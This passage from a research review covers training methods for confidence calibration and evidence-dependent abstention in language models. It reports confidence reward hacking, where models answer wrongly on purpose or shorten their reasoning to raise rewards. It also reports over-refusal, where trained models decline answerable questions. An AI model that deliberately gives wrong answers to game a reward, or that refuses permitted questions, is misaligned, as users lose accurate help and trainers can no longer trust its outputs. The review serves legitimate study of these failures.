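*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) trains only the model's confidence. The model answers first, then states its confidence c in that fixed answer. The reward is log c if the answer is right and log(1 − c) if it is wrong. This is negative cross-entropy, so it is also a proper scoring rule. On TriviaQA, this training lowered the calibration error of a Llama 3 model from 0.35 to 0.02 and raised its AUROC from 0.59 to 0.86, with no change in accuracy. Without further training, the model's calibration error also fell on MedQA, from 0.45 to 0.11, but stayed at about 0.29 on CommonsenseQA.

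### Rewards that favour wrong answers

The logarithmic reward is safe in *Rewarding Doubt* because the model can't change its answer to suit its confidence. The reward becomes risky when training affects the answer too. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies confidence reward hacking, in which a model can earn a higher reward by answering wrongly on purpose.

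One such reward doubles the Brier term in Damani and colleagues' formula. An honest model with probability p of being right then has an expected reward of p(2p − 1), which is negative whenever p is below 0.5. If p is 0.3, the model's best answer has an expected reward of −0.12, while a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 gets 0. Under the original formula, the best answer would have an expected reward of 0.09. If a logarithmic term replaces the Brier term, a deliberately wrong answer has the higher expected reward whenever p is below about 0.65.

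More questions fall below these limits when evidence is removed. Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on HotpotQA questions with all their sources, and separately on a version with two sources removed at random from each question. The table gives the resulting accuracy.

| Reward | All sources | Two removed, easy | Two removed, medium | Two removed, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 65.7% | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
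| Correctness and Brier | 65.0% | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness and double Brier | 65.1% | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness and logarithm | 64.7% | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

The choice of reward made little difference when the model had all the sources. With two removed, the logarithmic reward cut accuracy by more than two thirds even on easy questions, and by the largest proportion on hard ones. A developer who tested a reward only with all the sources present could miss this drop.

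Damani and colleagues knew from theory and from a simple guessing task that the logarithmic version could fail, but they saw no sign of this on HotpotQA. They may have missed it because the HotpotQA accuracy they report for that version comes from questions that kept all their supporting paragraphs. Their model was also larger than Tan and colleagues', so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

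Both risky rewards also drove accuracy to almost 0 on a set of difficult mathematics problems, so missing evidence isn't the only cause of such a drop. Reducing the weight of the logarithmic term to about a fifth prevented it, because honest answers then scored higher at every confidence the model could report.

Tan and colleagues also prove that the safe rewards, like the Brier score, are mixtures of scores at single thresholds, apart from constants. Damani and colleagues' reward gives threshold t a weight of 2(1 − t).

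### Which methods were tested with evidence removed?

In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni and colleagues used only TriviaQA's questions and answers, not the supporting documents that come with them. Their results show that a model can learn to tell when its memory is reliable, but not what would happen to its confidence if it received a document and then lost it.

*Language Agents for Hypothesis-driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025), from the same group, uses this reward in a diagnostic system where the evidence varies. The model starts with a patient's history and requests tests one at a time. After each result, it names the most likely of four abdominal diseases, gives a confidence from 0 to 10, and decides whether to request another test. Training therefore covers many incomplete records, and the model gathers evidence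 as it goes, which SuffiCE doesn't attempt. But the model learns only from the combinations of tests it chooses to request. Li and colleagues also point out that the evaluation doesn't compare changes in confidence with changes in success for the same patient.

Damani and colleagues removed evidence from some of their training questions. A third of the questions kept both supporting paragraphs, a third kept one and a third kept neither, and every question came with eight paragraphs in total. They built a test set in the same way but report only combined results for the three groups. Comparing those results with the ones from their intact test set gives some idea of the effect of removing evidence.

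The model trained on correctness alone was right 63% of the time on the intact questions and 46% of the time on the mixed ones. Its Brier scores were 0.37 and 0.54, exactly what a model would get by stating a confidence of 1 every time, so its confidence apparently didn't fall. The model trained with the Brier term was right 62% and 44% of the time, with calibration errors of 0.03 and 0.08. Average confidence can differ from accuracy by no more than the calibration error, so it must have been between about 0.59 and 0.65 on the intact questions and between about 0.36 and 0.52 on the mixed ones. That is a fall of between 7 and 29 points, while accuracy fell by 18. The two sets contain different questions, so this is a change in average confidence and may hide large errors on individual questions.

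In one example, both supporting paragraphs are missing. The question is what nationality the actor Jacques Sernas was, and the remaining text only lists films he appeared in. The untrained model answered "Italian" with a confidence of 0.8. The model trained with the Brier term answered "French" with a confidence of 0.4, explaining that the films were mostly French and Italian but that nothing in the text gave his nationality. The reference answer is "Lithuanian-born French", so the exact matching used in training would count "French" as wrong, which means the confidence that earns the most reward depends on how answers are marked as well as on the evidence.

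All of these methods calibrate confidence in a single answer or diagnosis. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) notes that earlier work of this kind doesn't train a model to predict whether it will eventually succeed at a long task. An agent that loses a file early may still find the information elsewhere, so its confidence in finishing the task might reasonably fall less than its confidence in an immediate answer.

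These rewards also handle admissions of missing evidence poorly. Some of Tan and colleagues' models learned to reply "Unknown" with a confidence of 0, which the reward treats as a wrong answer with well-judged confidence. On the evidence-based view, "Unknown" may be the right answer when the sources are gone, and the model should then be sure of it. Tan and colleagues leave open whether a model without the necessary information should say "not enough information" with 100% confidence or guess with a confidence near 0.

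## Training answers to depend on the evidence

SuffiCE and the calibration rewards train a model's confidence, while other methods train its answers. For example, a fact-checking model can be trained to reply "not enough information" when the sentence it needs is removed. Deng and colleagues developed one such method after measuring how often models without this training keep their verdicts when the evidence is removed.

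### Verdicts after the cited sentences are gone

They ran their four rounds of deletion on claims from FEVER and three smaller collections: Climate-FEVER, Check-COVID and SciFact, which uses research abstracts. An ideal fact-checker would lose all its accuracy after the first round. The table shows what percentage of its original accuracy each model kept after one round and after four.

| Model | FEVER | SciFact | Climate-FEVER | Check-COVID |
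|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 45 / 22 | 37 / 1 | 25 / 3 | 34 / 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 25 / 2 | 24 / 2 | 26 / 3 | 29 / 4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 33 / 5 | 26 / 0 | 20 / 0 | 31 / 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40 / 17 | 38 / 3 | 45 / 18 | 47 / 7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56 / 32 | 52 / 7 | 63 / 27 | 55 / 7 |

Deng and colleagues conclude that these models rely more on memory than on the evidence, but the fourth-round figures don't fit this well. GPT-4o-mini kept 37% of its accuracy on SciFact after one deletion but only 1% after four, though its memory hadn't changed. More likely, many of the verdicts survived because the text still contained evidence. On FEVER, the untrained models cited only 65–70% of the sentences that annotators had marked, so the first deletion often left some marked sentences in place.

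Memory better explains the verdicts that survived all four rounds of deletion, such as Llama's on FEVER, where many claims concern well-known subjects. The test may still understate memory's influence, because little relevant text remains after four deletions and the missing evidence is easier to notice.

Deng and colleagues found direct switches between "supported" and "refuted" in at most 3% of cases for any model and dataset. Nearly all the lost accuracy therefore came from changes to "not enough information".

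### REAL

The training method, REAL, shows the model each FEVER claim twice. With the full passage, the target is the correct verdict and its citations. With the evidence deleted, the target is "not enough information" and no citations. The loss is

loss = −log P(verdict, citations | claim, full passage) − log P("not enough information", no citations | claim, passage without the evidence)

Suppose a model gives the first target a probability of 0.9 and the second 0.3. The loss is 0.11 + 1.20 = 1.31, and raising the second probability to 0.9 lowers it to 0.21. Ordinary fine-tuning uses only the first term, which is 0.11 in both cases, so it never penalises a verdict that stays the same after the evidence is removed.

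Before REAL, *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence* (2022) also trained on copies of passages with evidence removed. It included other copies with an irrelevant sentence added and left their labels unchanged, which should discourage a model from treating every edited passage as insufficient.

The next table compares REAL with a version of Llama 3.1 8B that had the same annotations but saw only full passages.

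| Dataset | Accuracy, full passages only | Accuracy, REAL | Accuracy lost after one deletion, full passages only | Accuracy lost after one deletion, REAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 96.1% | 95.7% | 11% | 99% |
| SciFact | 91.1% | 89.4% | 14% | 92% |
| Climate-FEVER | 84.8% | 74.9% | 8% | 96% |
| Check-COVID | 91.1% | 88.9% | 13% | 93% |

The last two columns are percentages of the original accuracy. REAL made the model withdraw almost all its verdicts immediately, including on three collections it hadn't trained on. Qwen2.5-7B responded similarly, losing 87–99% of its accuracy after one deletion. Both Llama versions cited about 86% of the marked sentences on FEVER, so better citations don't explain the difference between them.

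The comparison overstates REAL's advantage, because fine-tuning on full passages made Llama worse. Before fine-tuning, Llama lost 44% of its FEVER accuracy after one deletion. Deng and colleagues excluded all claims labelled "not enough information", so the fine-tuned Llama was never trained on an example of that verdict. A model trained on FEVER's own unanswerable claims would be a fairer baseline. Without those claims, the test also can't measure how REAL handles a passage that never contained the evidence.

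### Lost accuracy and leftover evidence

REAL improves on untrained Llama's accuracy on all four collections, and Deng and colleagues say it doesn't sacrifice fact-checking performance. But the table shows a small loss of accuracy on three collections and a ten-point loss on Climate-FEVER, whose texts are separate sentences from several sources. A model trained on passages with missing sentences may mistake disconnected text for incomplete text, although the accuracy figures alone aren't enough to confirm this.

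Another difficulty is that annotators left some supporting sentences unmarked. If one remains after the deletion, REAL trains the model to answer "not enough information" when the passage still contains enough. Deng and colleagues therefore had three other language models search each passage for evidence, and also deleted the sentences that at least two of them chose.

Leaving out this step hardly affected how often the model withdrew its verdicts, but on Climate-FEVER it lowered the model's F1 for citing the marked sentences from 67 to 41. Most of the step's benefit probably came from showing the model more complete citations, since the extra annotations also raised F1 from 45 to 67 for the version trained only on full passages, where nothing had been deleted. Deng and colleagues instead blame evidence left behind in the shortened passages, and acknowledge that they can't guarantee its removal.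 How much this leftover evidence harms REAL is still unclear.

### Rewarding a model for getting both versions right

REAL calculates the loss on each version separately and adds the two together. EviBench's training method, from Shan and colleagues, also gives a bonus when the model handles both versions of a question correctly. The two versions share a question about a product but differ in the images, video, speech or text supplied. Some of these changes leave the answer the same, some change it, and some make the question impossible to answer.

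Each response contains six scored fields, including the chosen option, the state of the evidence, the cited sources and whether to abstain. For a pair of responses, one to each version,

reward = average of the two separate rewards + 0.25 × (total weight of the fields that are right in both)

The citation field has a weight of 0.40, and each of the other fields has a weight of 0.12. If one version is answerable and the other isn't, a model that always abstains or always answers gets the abstention field right for only one of them, so that field adds nothing to its bonus.

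The models first learned from 7,996 worked examples and then from the paired rewards. Each table cell gives the percentage of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained, then the percentage of answerable questions on which it abstained needlessly.

| Model | Untrained | After worked examples | After paired rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 16 / 26 | 53 / 23 | 59 / 16 |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 23 / 27 | 83 / 13 | 89 / 11 |
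| TLive-Omni-4B | 47 / 23 | 92 / 29 | 99 / 27 |
| TLive-Omni-9B | 56 / 33 | 86 / 26 | 95 / 26 |

Most of the gain came from the worked examples. The paired rewards raised correct abstention by another six to eight points without increasing needless abstention in any of the four models. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the same questions increased needless abstention in three of them.

It is unclear how much of this improvement comes from the pairing. Shan and colleagues tested four reduced versions of the method, three of which still rewarded a model for being right on both halves of a pair. On Qwen2.5-Omni, all four did about as well as the worked examples alone, with correct abstention between 50% and 54%. If the reward for pairs were the main cause, the three versions that kept some form of it should have kept some of the improvement.

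### Answering from memory with a warning

Both of these methods train a model to withhold an answer that the evidence doesn't support, even if the model knows it. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, let the model give such an answer as long as it says that the evidence is insufficient. (The quiz questions in Zhang and colleagues' study are also called GRACE, but the two are unrelated.)

The model earns 0.5 points for using the required format and another point for judging correctly whether the passages are sufficient. If they are, it can earn more by quoting the right evidence and answering correctly. If they aren't, it earns 1.5 points for saying so. It may then answer from memory, but this answer doesn't affect the reward.

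This allows the two-part reply suggested earlier for the Queen claim: the passage doesn't establish it, but it is almost certainly true. But training doesn't reward the model for answering accurately from memory, or for answering from memory at all.

The table shows what percentage of answerable questions the models got right, and what percentage of questions with insufficient passages they flagged, before and after training. QASPER contains questions about scientific papers.

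| Model and questions | Answerable, right | Insufficient, flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, QASPER | 78.8 → 74.3 | 42.2 → 74.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, HotpotQA | 89.5 → 91.6 | 60.8 → 66.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, QASPER | 70.6 → 70.1 | 30.7 → 74.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HotpotQA | 27.4 → 88.9 | 89.2 → 44.6 |

On QASPER, both models became much better at identifying insufficient passages after training, but Qwen's score on answerable questions fell by about four and a half points. On HotpotQA, Llama had declined to answer far too often before training. Afterward, it answered most answerable questions but flagged only half as many insufficient passages. The prompts before and after training also differed, so the training may not account for all of these changes.

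### Rewarding dependence on part of an image

*Evidence-RL* (2026) trains vision models without teaching them to abstain. It gives a higher reward to correct answers that depend on the relevant part of the image. For each answer, it hides a region containing an object that may be relevant, and measures

support drop = log P(answer | full image) − log P(answer | image with the region hidden)

It does the same for three other regions of equal area, then calculates a margin m and a reward:

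m = tanh((drop for the relevant region − average drop for the others) / standard deviation of the others)

reward = correctness × ½(1 + tanh(m/0.2)) + 0.1m

Suppose an answer is fully correct, and hiding the other regions causes an average drop of 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.2. If hiding the relevant region causes a drop of 0.3, m is 0.46 and the reward is 1.04. If the drop is only 0.1, m is −0.46 and the reward is −0.04. In one training example, two responses correctly counted four wheels. The response based on the usual number for a car received a reward of 0.11, and the response based on finding the wheels in the picture received 0.78.

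The subtraction serves the same purpose as the random masks in Lan and colleagues' measure. The relevant regions are boxes around objects in an existing photo collection, and nobody checked that each box contained the evidence for its question. They still did much better than random object boxes, which reduced the average margin from 0.268 to 0.015.

Training raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average score on nine tests from 61.2 to 67.1. Its largest gain, from 12.2 to 26.4, was on FREAK, a set of images that contradict common expectations, such as a rickshaw with three tyres. These scores suggest that the model relies less on what is usually true, but they don't measure whether it would withdraw its answer if someone covered the third tyre.

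The method also had the unwelcome effect of making the model decline some ScienceQA questions that came with a blank image. One was whether a cement truck has a mass of 20 tons, 20 pounds or 20 ounces. The untrained model chose the right answer, while the trained one replied "Cannot determine from image". General knowledge is enough to answer this question, so even the evidence-based view gives little reason to decline unless the instructions exclude such knowledge.

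The model seems to have kept its knowledge, because its average accuracy on eight text-only tests fell by just 0.27 points. It apparently learned not to use that knowledge when given an uninformative image. *Evidence-RL* describes such cases as the intended behaviour but does not report how common they are.

A model can exploit this kind of reward. One variant of the method averaged the support drop over every token of the written reasoning instead of measuring it only on the final answer. The model raised its average by shortening its reasoning to 3.6 tokens on counting questions, compared with 49.3 when the reward covered only the answer. Asked how many beds were in a picture, it wrote "The beds" and then the number.

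### Refusing answerable questions

Training can favour abstention because it is often the easier way to earn a reward. Suppose a correct answer and a correct abstention each earn one point. A model assigns a 60% probability to the evidence being sufficient, and would answer correctly 60% of the time if it were. Answering then earns 0.36 points on average and abstaining earns 0.40, so abstaining is the better choice even though the evidence is probably sufficient.

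*Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) describes this bias and addresses it by mixing irrelevant text into sufficient evidence while still requiring an answer, so that the model doesn't learn to answer only from clean passages. The GRACE reward also reduces the problem, by giving a point for recognising sufficient evidence even if the answer is wrong.

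Contradictory training examples can also make a model refuse questions it could have answered, as *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (2024) found. If a model knows the answer to only one of two very similar questions, the training data may label that one with its answer and the other with "I don't know".

Zhao and colleagues report the most extreme result. They trained Qwen3-4B with TrustAlign, an earlier method that teaches models to refuse when documents are inadequate. On HotpotQA, the trained model flagged 96.6% of the questions with insufficient passages, but the share of answerable questions it answered correctly fell from 89.5% to 11.5%. Over-refusal can also vary between training runs. Ahmed and colleagues trained the same vision model four times, and the resulting models declined between 3.5% and 25.0% of questions that came with the right image.

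Over-refusal doesn't always come from this kind of training. The six proprietary models in EviBench were only prompted, and they still abstained on 16–22% of the answerable questions. A study that reports a 20% over-refusal rate after training therefore also needs to give the rate before training.

### Learning what a removal looks like

A model may learn to recognise signs that evidence was removed without learning to judge what remains. This happened with the vision model that Ahmed and colleagues trained only on real and blank images. Zhao and colleagues saw a milder version with text. When their sufficient examples contained only supporting passages and their insufficient ones contained only random distractors, the model flagged 59.8% of the insufficient HotpotQA examples, compared with 66.2% for the full method. The difference is about 13 questions, but the evidence the model quoted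 was also much less accurate.

The full method selected passages in five ways, some of which produced distractors closely related to the question. It also replaced supporting passages instead of deleting them, so the number of passages didn't indicate whether any were missing.

REAL's main test uses the same kind of deletion as its training. Deng and colleagues don't include a control that deletes an equal amount of irrelevant text, so a model that said "not enough information" after any deletion would do just as well after the first round. The results on other collections make such a crude shortcut less likely, but a control like Lei and Liu's would test for it directly. EviBench is better protected against it because more than half of its examples lack a source but are still answerable, and a model that abstained whenever something was missing would fail all of those.

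### A changed answer and a changed confidence

A fact-checker that switches from "supported" to "not enough information" could have a confidence of 0.51 or 0.99 in its new answer. REAL's loss is lowest when "not enough information" has a probability of 1, whether the remaining text is about something else or strongly hints that the claim is true. SuffiCE's targets instead vary with how often the model succeeds.

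The EviBench models state a confidence in their whole decision, including any decision to abstain. Shan and colleagues left this number out of both stages of training, so a model could learn to abstain correctly while its stated confidence remained uninformative. The GRACE method doesn't require a stated confidence. *Evidence-RL* rewards a model for lowering its answer's probability more when the relevant region is hidden than when other regions are, but sets no target for the size of the drop. If hiding the relevant region lowers a model's success rate by 10 points, the model could earn the same reward for a large fall in probability as for a small one.

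In *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared how two training methods affected refusals and confidence in small Qwen and Llama models. R-tuning teaches a model to say "I don't know" to questions it previously got wrong. In-context fine-tuning adds helpful or irrelevant passages to the training questions and teaches the model to refuse only if neither the passages nor its memory contains the answer. R-tuning made over-refusal worse and in-context fine-tuning reduced it, but models that got better at refusing were not reliably better calibrated or more accurate.

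Zhou and colleagues' results for untrained models show why the two need separate tests. On English questions, they measured a Llama model's confidence by the agreement among 16 sampled answers. Its Brier score was 0.026 with one helpful passage among nine irrelevant ones, 0.127 with no passages and 0.192 with ten irrelevant ones. With ten irrelevant passages, the model also refused many questions that it could have answered from memory. The Brier scores exclude these refusals, so the 0.192 covers only the questions the model still answered, and its confidence in those answers was the least reliable of the three conditions.
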